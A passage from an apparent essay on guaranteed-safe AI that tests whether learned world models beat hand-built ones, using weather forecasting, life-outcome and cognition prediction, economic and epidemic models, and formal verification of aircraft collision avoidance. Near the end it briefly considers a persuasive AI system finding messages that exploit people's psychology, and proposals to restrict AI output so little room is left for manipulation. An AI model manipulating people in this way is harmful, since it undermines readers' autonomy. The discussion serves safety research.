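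(*R f* + *B y*) / (*R* + *B*)

which lies closer to whichever source is more reliable. ECMWF solves a much larger version of this problem, in which the estimate must also fit observations made at different times.

Small errors in the analysis grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. The centre therefore also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the 50 forecasts disagree about a particular day, the weather that day is hard to predict.

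The IFS is an awkward example for Sutton's account of hand-built knowledge because it benefits from more computation, which allows a finer grid. But it can't improve directly from the archive of past weather, so experts have to devise better approximations, which takes time and money.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a Google DeepMind network that learned from that archive. It receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. Each state has 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe, or some 236 million numbers in all. The network *f* predicts the change over the next six hours:

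*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *f*(*X*ₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁)

The program feeds each prediction back in as input and produces a ten-day forecast after 40 rounds. The network has 36.7 million parameters and contains no equations of motion, but its designers built in the geometry of the globe as a mesh of triangles along which information travels. They trained it on weather from 1979 to 2017 to reduce the squared error of its predictions, at first one step ahead and eventually twelve.

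In tests on 2018 weather, GraphCast was more accurate than the IFS's single high-resolution forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, where a target is one variable at one height and one lead time. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in training. GraphCast produced a forecast in less than a minute on one chip, while the IFS, which used a finer grid, needed about an hour on a supercomputer.

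Scoring by squared error favors blurry forecasts. If a storm will strike one of two towns, each equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts half a storm over each. GraphCast's forecasts get blurrier the further ahead they predict. To test whether this explained its success, Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that minimized each model's error, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of the targets.

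*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) avoided the blur by training a network to generate one possible future at a time. The network starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. Different noise gives a different future, so repeated runs produce an ensemble. A 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes. According to Nature Asia, the published version beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

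### ECMWF's own learned system

ECMWF also built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and began using it operationally in February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physical models, with each forecast using about a thousandth of the energy. The centre added an ensemble of 51 learned forecasts in July. Both run alongside the IFS, the centre's physical model.

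ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from May 2026, reports that errors in its learned model, the AIFS, are 5% to 15% lower than those in its physical model, the IFS, for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to an extra day of warning. The AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but tends to underestimate their strength. It has a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS, which ECMWF still calls indispensable for fine detail. The AIFS overtook the IFS even though the IFS's forecasts improved more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade.

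Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its latest model can give an extra day of warning of cyclones. In December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) described ECMWF's first experimental learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues are more reserved. They compared single forecasts for 2024 from weather services on several continents. Three networks that follow GraphCast's design had errors close to those of the IFS, and ECMWF's own network did better. But all the learned models had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. A Chinese network had the lowest errors beyond a week because it smoothed out whatever it couldn't predict. The learned models also produce only some of the quantities that weather services need. The comparison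 did not include ensembles, in which learned models such as GenCast largely avoid the smoothing.

Weather forecasting supports premise 1 of the objection more strongly than computer vision did. Physicists can write the laws governing the atmosphere as equations, whereas nobody had equations for a pedestrian, so Rezende's suggestion would have favoured the physical model. The suggestion fits the order of events better. Lam and colleagues note that machine learning first helped with problems such as predicting rain in the next few hours, for which accurate equations were less available, and only later with forecasts several days ahead. Even in those longer forecasts, the physical model represents processes smaller than a grid cell incompletely, and a network can learn some of what the parametrisations miss.

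### Where the training data came from

GraphCast, GenCast and the AIFS all learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since the 1940s. Scientists make such a *reanalysis* by using data assimilation to combine decades of old observations with one version of the physical model. The model supplied much of the reanalysis where instruments were sparse. The AIFS also learns from the IFS's recent analyses and starts each forecast from one, so it still depends on traditional forecasting, as ECMWF acknowledges.

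An upgrade in May 2026 showed how closely the learned model depends on the physical one. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that ECMWF had improved the IFS's treatment of the ocean and of snow on sea ice. This changed the analyses that the AIFS starts from, which temporarily made its forecasts worse. Retraining the AIFS on five months of data from a prototype of the new IFS helped, but errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground were still up to 30% higher than before the upgrade when each version was scored against its own analysis. The deterioration was less evident when forecasts were compared with actual observations.

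Learned models have taken over forecasting next week's weather from today's, but they still depend on a hand-built model to produce the analysis, the estimate of today's weather. ECMWF is now testing a network in real time that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. If it becomes as accurate as the AIFS, ECMWF's learned forecasting model, this dependence will largely end.

Hybrid models combine physical simulation with machine learning. Price and colleagues describe NeuralGCM, in which conventional code solves the large-scale equations and neural networks replace the parametrisations. Its forecasts were competitive with operational ensembles, but it ran on a much coarser grid. Price and colleagues thought it would be hard to scale up. Weather services have mostly chosen instead to run a physical model and repeatedly adjust its largest patterns towards a learned forecast,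 while the physical model calculates the detail. In McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison, the Canadian and British hybrids roughly matched the IFS's accuracy and kept much more realistic detail than the networks that guided them.

### Record-breaking weather

A safety case depends more on rare events than on ordinary days. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on weather outside the range of their training data. For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, a total of 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring places often broke records in the same heatwave, so there were far fewer independent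 events.

Most of the learned models beat the IFS's single forecast across all the data, but the IFS beat all of them on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each network had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), the final version of the study, reaches the same conclusion and cautions against relying on AI models alone for early warnings.

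Part of this result comes from the scoring. If *Y* is the temperature and *t* the old record, and a forecaster loses points only on days when *Y* > *t*, the best strategy under squared error is to predict

E[*Y* | *Y* > *t*]

every day. This forecast is always above the record, so it raises a false alarm on almost every ordinary day, and the score never counts one. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other tests that do count false alarms, which also favoured the IFS.

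Biegert and colleagues (2026), including Zhang, who led the earlier study, revisited the question with data from 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The IFS's single forecast missed 47% of heat records, against 73% for the learned model Aurora. But the IFS predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of its predictions were false alarms, compared with 29% of Aurora's. Which model scored better depended on how heavily the score penalised misses and false alarms. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted one.

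All these learned models issue a single forecast, close to the average of what might happen, so their forecasts are rarely extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) instead compared ensembles, testing WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, and Google's newer WeatherNext 2 on heat over land in 2022. The comparison also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to past forecasts. The Brier score in the table is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of a record and *o* is 1 if the record was broken and 0 otherwise.

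| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The learned models also did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. At those stations, 62–63% of heat records were hotter than every IFS forecast, and 50–52% were hotter than every learned one. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the ranking varied with the time of day and the score used.

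For heat, newer learned models have overturned the broad conclusion that physical models forecast record-breaking events better. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same data, but so far these models' heat forecasts have been no worse than the physical ensemble's. The new study covers only one variable in one year, and it doesn't show how learned ensembles would do on record rain or cyclones.

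### What either model offers a proof

Scientists can point to the line of code in the IFS that moves heat between cells and explain which physical law it comes from, but they can't do this with GraphCast's weights. Someone who hoped that legible, hand-written models would support proofs might therefore expect the IFS to offer guarantees that learned models lack.

The physics-based IFS doesn't appear to offer any guaranteed limit on how wrong its next forecast can be. Its developers know that the equations on the grid are approximate, that the parametrisations are rougher still and that the starting state is partly a guess. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that even established physical models have trouble balancing their energy budgets. Forecasters judge both the IFS and the learned AIFS by average errors and scores, which don't limit the error of any single forecast.

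The ensemble is only a sample of the possible states, while a verifier needs the full set. Even if the real weather and each of 50 forecasts were equally likely to be the hottest, the real weather would be hotter than every forecast one time in 51, or about 2% of the time. The actual ensemble does worse on the days that matter. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its heat record, the temperature was higher than in any of the IFS forecasts made only twelve hours earlier, so a proof that treated the ensemble as covering every possibility would have been false.

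Suppose engineers tried to calculate a real bound. Let *e*ₖ be the largest possible error after *k* steps, *L* the most by which one step can multiply an existing error, and *δ* the most that the approximations can add in a step. Then

*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₖ + *δ*

and the initial error alone contributes up to *L*ⁿ *e*₀ after *n* steps. If *L* were just 1.01, this factor would reach about 200 million over the 1,920 steps of a ten-day forecast. A starting error of a tenth of a degree would give a bound of 20 million degrees. Real errors stop growing long before that, because two states of the atmosphere can differ only so much. But a verifier that falls back on this fact can promise only that next week's weather will be within the range of possible weather. The guarantee is sound and nearly vacuous.

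Writing the model by hand therefore didn't make it verifiable. The workshop robot's brake model supports a proof because it covers one quantity over a fraction of a second, and engineers can measure the worst case. A neural network can also meet simple conditions like this. *WP-MIP* mentions learned forecasts with negative rainfall, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that building physical constraints into the network substantially improved its rain forecasts. If the last layer outputs max(0, *z*), for example, a one-line proof shows that the forecast can never contain negative rain, whatever the weights are, but it doesn't establish whether it will rain.

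The success of learned forecasts is thus good evidence that premise 1 can hold even where the science is strong, but forecasters had no proofs to give up when they switched. They have managed without proofs because most users need probabilities. If preparing for a heatwave costs *C* and being unprepared would cost *D*, it pays to prepare whenever the probability of the heatwave exceeds *C*/*D*. Price and colleagues considered heat of a kind expected about once in seven years, with preparation costing a twentieth of the possible loss. By a standard measure of economic value, GenCast's forecasts for the next day were worth 1.9 times as much as those of ECMWF's ensemble.

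An engineer who needs a guarantee can often avoid relying on a forecast. To keep a construction crane from falling, the engineer can prove that it stays upright in any wind up to a stated speed, and add a runtime monitor, here a wind gauge that stops work well before the wind reaches that speed. The proof also requires a limit on how fast the wind can rise while the crew makes the crane safe. That limit has to hold for minutes rather than days, and the forecast is needed only to plan the week's work.

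## Models of people, economies and epidemics

Nobody has equations of motion for people, so hand-built models should be weakest here and premise 1 of the objection strongest. Unlike the weather, people also react to predictions and policies, so any model of them, learned or hand-built, is harder to use in a safety proof.

### Predicting how lives turn out

In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict what had happened to several thousand American families. A long-running study had followed children born in large US cities around 2000 and had interviewed parents, teachers and later the children themselves. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the design. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They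 also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The score was

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everybody scores 0.

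The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome or a close proxy, measured at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse. The entries' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the true outcomes.

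Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (0.62), but sex and height percentile at age nine alone predicted height almost as well. The results so far use half of the families, and standard methods rather than the newest ones.

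Someone who follows Sutton could object that a few thousand families is very little data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this objection. It reports on a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people, and others used government records on the whole population, with about 4 million people to train on. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of actual parents a model found with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. The two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample.

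| Model | Government records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on a few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Regression on whether people said they wanted a child, and when | – | 0.64 |
| Transformer trained on life histories | 0.57 | – |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | – |
| Best entry (combined decision trees) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance in conception and pregnancy | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

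Machine learning clearly outperformed the demographic regression, but the methods closest to Sutton's ideal did no better than older ones. Training on more than about 100,000 cases improved performance little. The best models performed well below the estimated ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their errors.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of any prediction *f*(*X*) into two parts:

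E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The first part of the prediction error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The second is how far the model's prediction is from the average outcome for such people. More computation can reduce only the second. To find out where the first comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households. One boy, with a predicted grade average of 3.15, got 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. One girl's father died after the last survey. Data up to age nine could not include either event, so a world model that covers a particular person's next six years has to allow for very different outcomes.

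### Centaur and its critics

Learned models do better in psychology experiments, where people make many similar choices in quick succession. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on human choices. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all written out as text.

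The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and compared Centaur's predictions for them with those of 14 existing models, including a version of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. Its average −log *p* for the choice each person made was 0.44, against 0.56 for the older models, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur also kept its lead when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option. Premise 1 therefore holds for predicting choices in experiments, though by a modest margin.

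Several critics doubted that Centaur had learned how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the hand-built models on all four tasks they tried, which suggested that it relied on statistical patterns in the sequence of answers. Its predictions did get worse, so the instructions had some effect. Science (2025) reported objections that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition.

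The criticism most relevant to world models comes from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025). Centaur normally predicts a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, but a simulator has to produce the whole sequence itself. In one task, a player chooses between two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on most trials but will never switch when run on its own. Some runs of Centaur never switched either. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a hand-built model beat it at both prediction and simulation. On another task, which measures how much people explore, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the main human pattern.

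Later work answers part of the charge about shortcuts. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. When they hid what participants saw and what feedback they got, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so the sequence of choices alone could not explain their success. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did better, but only three of the 14 beat the best model with no training on human choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), by Centaur's team, found that such training does improve predictions on new tasks, but that telling a language model a participant's age, education and other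 details barely helped it predict that person's choices.

A learned model can also help people write a better one by hand. In one task, participants chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to explain the choices, turned its explanation into a formula, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. They then revised the formula into a weighted average of two simple rules, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best expert. The revised formula fitted the data as well as Centaur (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better) and is easy to read. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found in Centaur's simulated data can carry over to real people, at least in a task close to its training data. Both results concern narrow laboratory choices.

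### When a new policy changes behaviour

Economists have a long-standing reason to distrust models fitted to past behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relation found under one policy can disappear under another. Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows

*u* = 5 − 0.5 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ)

where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. For years people expect 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%, and a model fitted to such years will conclude that higher inflation buys lower unemployment. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

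This is the standard argument for structural models, which derive behaviour from assumptions about preferences, technology and expectations that are meant to stay the same when policy changes. They are hand-engineered, with some parameters fitted to data. More data from the old policy would not fix the fitted relation, though data from several policies might. The argument doesn't show that any given structural model is right, because the model's assumptions about preferences may be wrong too.

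Structural models have forecast poorly, but so have the alternatives. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested a leading structural model of the US economy in a period of stable growth and inflation. It forecast both very poorly, and statistical models and professional forecasters did just as badly. Edge and Gürkaynak pointed out that the model itself implies roughly this result, because a central bank that offsets every change in inflation it can foresee leaves only the surprises. Forecasting accuracy in such a period is therefore a poor test of whether a model correctly predicts the effects of a new policy.

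The same problem arises in epidemics. A basic hand-built model divides the population *N* into people who can catch the disease (*S*), people who are infectious (*I*) and people who have recovered:

d*I*/d*t* = *β S I* / *N* − *γ I*

Here *γ* is the rate of recovery and *β* depends on how often people meet. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow about twentyfold in 30 days if *γ* is 0.1 per day and *β* is 0.2. If people see the news and halve their contacts, infections stop growing, so the forecast depends on behaviour even when the biology stays the same.

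*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models, of which only two-thirds beat a naive baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast combined models of many kinds. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead. Neither approach won outright, and one of the better single models combined the two, using equations like the one above with a changing *β* fitted statistically. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reported that an AI system had written 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official US combined forecast.

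Lucas's argument applies directly to safety proofs, because deploying a capable AI system is a change of policy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles of testing might stop being good evidence if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. A world model fitted to how people behaved before the system was deployed has the same weakness.

### Leaving behaviour open

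The alternative to predicting people is the nondeterminism that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. For a pedestrian, the simplest set of possible behaviours contains every movement up to some top speed *w*. Suppose a person is close to a moving car and stands *d* metres to the side of its path. The car travels at speed *v*, takes *τ* seconds to react and brakes with deceleration of at least *b*. The specification is that the car never touches anyone while it is moving. It is enough that the car can always stop before the person could reach its path:

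*τ* + *v*/*b* ≤ *d*/*w*

With *τ* = 0.5 seconds and *b* = 5 metres per second squared, a car going at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If people move no faster than a brisk 2 metres per second, the car can keep that speed as long as everyone near it is at least five metres from its path. This is easy on a wide, empty road, but on a street where people stand two metres away, the car has to slow to 9 kilometres an hour.

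But some people run, and a speed limit that covers everyone has to be about 12 metres per second, which turns the five metres into 30. A sprinter could cover two metres in 0.17 seconds, which is less than the car's reaction time, so the car could not move at all on the narrow street. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that people on the pavement won't sprint into the road, just as designers of driving systems make assumptions about other drivers, but the guarantee fails whenever somebody breaks the assumption. They can also put up a fence, which restricts people's movements in reality as well as in the model.

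A nondeterministic model that limits people's behavior only by what is physically possible has an advantage over any forecast, because it isn't affected by Lucas's argument that people change their behavior in response to policy. For example, pedestrians may learn that cautious cars always stop, and start stepping out in front of them. This would make a model fitted to their old habits inaccurate, but a proof that allows for every physically possible movement already covers the new behavior.

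Economies and epidemics have fewer useful limits of this kind. A proof that leaves *β* anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2 must allow for anything from a flat epidemic to a twentyfold increase within a month, a range too wide to help a hospital plan much. Sometimes the specification can avoid the problem. A trading system that can only buy shares outright with £10,000 can't lose more than that, whatever prices do, but this doesn't guarantee that its trades are any good.

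Persuasion is the hardest case. Supporters of safety proofs want them partly for AI systems that could model and exploit human psychology, and critics have asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Let *M*(*x*, *u*) be the set of things a reader in state *x* might do after reading message *u*. The limits of the human body keep the equivalent set small for movement, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what words can lead a person to do. If *M* contains everything the reader is physically able to do, it is the same set for every message, so a verifier that has to rule out harmful actions by the reader would reject a bus timetable as well as a skilled fraudster's message.

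A model like Centaur could narrow the set, but the result would not be sound, because Centaur estimates how likely each choice is without ruling any out. A persuasive AI system might also find messages for which the estimates are wrong, much as attackers found positions that KataGo misjudged. The specification is also unclear, because good advice changes what people do too.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely concede that it does not suit chatbots. For very capable systems, they suggest restricting what the AI can communicate. Suppose a verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to give or withhold it, which is one bit of information and leaves almost no room for manipulation. If the proof allows *k* bits of choice, the AI has 2*ᵏ* possible messages. This restriction could work for finding the cheapest railway timetable, given a rule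 for breaking ties. It would exclude teaching, advice and ordinary conversation, which rarely have only one correct answer.

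## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs from a coarse model

Pilots are as hard to predict as anyone else, but a collision avoidance system needs to model less than a minute of their behaviour, and in that time they can do little except climb, descend or turn. Aviation therefore gives the strongest support to the reply that a crude hand-written model can be good enough.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic consists of many rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reported that nobody could still justify some of these rules, and that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others. It proposed that engineers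 model how aircraft behave and let a computer work out the best advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this approach for ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS.

### A table computed from five variables

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version. In its simplest model, an intruder flies straight towards the aircraft that carries the system. The model has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the state of any advisory the pilot has received. Vertical speeds drift at random until the pilot responds, which happens exactly five seconds after a first advisory. Dividing the variables into steps, such as 100 feet of altitude, gives 8.7 million states.

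The engineers also set costs. A near collision costs 1, a first alert 0.01 and a reversal of earlier advice another 0.01. If *Jₖ*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost over the next *k* seconds from state *s*, then

*Jₖ*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *Jₖ*₋₁(*s′*)]

where *C* is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, *T* is the probability that state *s′* comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Starting from *J*₀ = 0, a single processor core can fill in the whole table in less than a minute. In flight, the system looks up its current state and gives the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

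When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table may delay an alert until it is clearer which of them will end up higher. According to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

ACAS X combines the two approaches that Sutton contrasts, computation and hand-built knowledge. Computation replaced hand-written rules for choosing advisories, as Sutton would predict. Computers were not powerful enough for this when engineers first designed TCAS. But people wrote the model that the computation uses. AlphaZero also combined hand-written rules with a computed policy, but the rules of chess are exact, while ACAS X's model of flight is crude.

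Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their tables in a much richer model to find out how much their own model's crudeness mattered. Kochenderfer and other colleagues had earlier derived the richer model from nine months of radar recordings. It used 16 variables just to describe the start of an encounter, and its aircraft could turn.

| Logic | Encounters with a near collision | Encounters with an alert |
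|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Table from one simple model | 0.09% | 93.2% |
| Table from three simple models, assuming the worst | 0.03% | 96.3% |
| The same, with a higher cost for alerts | 0.29% | 83.1% |

The three simple models differed in how much the aircraft's vertical speed varied at random. At each step, the calculation used whichever model gave the worst score. Dalrymple similarly wants a policy to do acceptably in the least favourable of several world models.

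The radar-based model was surely more realistic than the five-variable one, so premise 1 of the objection probably holds here. But the table from one simple model led to about one-thirteenth as many near collisions as TCAS, with almost the same number of alerts.

Omissions from the model caused problems. In 2012, simulations of a more developed version showed 47% less collision risk than TCAS and 40% fewer alerts overall. But that version gave over a third more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers had not modelled those approaches. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can also suffer when pilots do not respond as the model assumes. They addressed this by giving the model a probability distribution over pilots' responses.

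### Proving which advice is safe

A low expected cost does not guarantee safety, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers to write a separate model for proofs, presented in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The model is *hybrid*, meaning that it combines continuous motion with discrete events, in this case the advisories. Both aircraft fly in straight lines when seen from above, and the intruder's vertical speed stays constant. The model allows a range of pilot responses. After an advisory to climb, for example, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised speed, and may then climb faster than advised.

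Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it can't have a near collision. They defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For an intruder in level flight, at horizontal distance *r* and height *h* above the aircraft, with closing speed *c*, an advisory to climb is safe if at every future time *t*

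|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *y*(*t*) − *h* > 100

where *y*(*t*) is the least height the aircraft can have gained by then.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot responds immediately to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. That aircraft gains at least 39 feet in the first 3.1 seconds and at least 25 feet in every second after that, so it is at least 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet a second, the advisory is safe as long as they are at least 6,100 feet apart when it arrives. A slower reaction increases the distance needed. In the version of the model with a delay, the pilot may also accelerate up or down at a third of gravity before responding.

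*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses these proofs as a case study, gives the theorem in a compact form:

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((advisory; ?*L* ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] *nocol*

Here *init* stands for some simple starting conditions, and *L* means that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test *L* or does nothing ("skip"). The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star means that there can be any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that *nocol*, the absence of a near collision, holds for every possible outcome of those rounds. Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid models.

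### Checking 648 billion table entries

The theorem applies to any system whose advisories all pass the test. The ACAS X table was not designed to meet this condition, so Jeannin and colleagues compared its advice with the safe regions at all 648.6 billion combinations of values in its grid. With a three-second reaction time, 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test but another would have passed.

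The remaining 97.7% includes states in which no advisory passes, for instance because the aircraft are already too close, so not all of it was proved safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories...*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) gave separate figures for the 196 billion states in which the pilot has no active advisory. About 15 billion of these, or 8%, were counterexamples. In another 10 to 13 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, no advisory passed.

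Many of the counterexamples were harmless. The 2015 model required an advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The 2016 paper therefore added a proof for advisories that can still be corrected by a later one. Under this condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million.

In one of the more serious cases, the aircraft was climbing and would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude. The table advised the pilot not to climb, which led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was that the table estimated the time to horizontal conflict inaccurately, and the developers began improving those estimates. They had independently found a similar fault in their own simulations. Jeannin and colleagues also turned counterexamples into stress tests for the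 full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. The designers accepted some of the others because an earlier alert would have disturbed pilots who probably didn't need it.

It helped that the proof used its own model. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) had calculated the probability of undesirable events in a model based on the one behind the table, so their analysis shared many of that model's assumptions. The proof's hybrid model is also crude, but it treats motion as continuous, and its safe regions remain valid when the developers change the table.

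Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the ACAS X developers how to build the safe regions into the system. One option was to check each advisory before the pilot received it and replace any that failed, which would be a small version of ARIA's gatekeeper.

These results did not prove that ACAS X is safe. The comparison covered only the grid points, but the real system interpolates between them and can select an advisory that is not the best at any neighbouring point. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors. More importantly, real intruders turn and change their vertical speed, so the hybrid model is not a sound over-approximation of real encounters.

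In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended on TCAS's advice. The 2015 theorem would not have applied to either crew, because it assumes that the pilot obeys the advisory and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats an encounter as a game in which the two pilots' choices may conflict.

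### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

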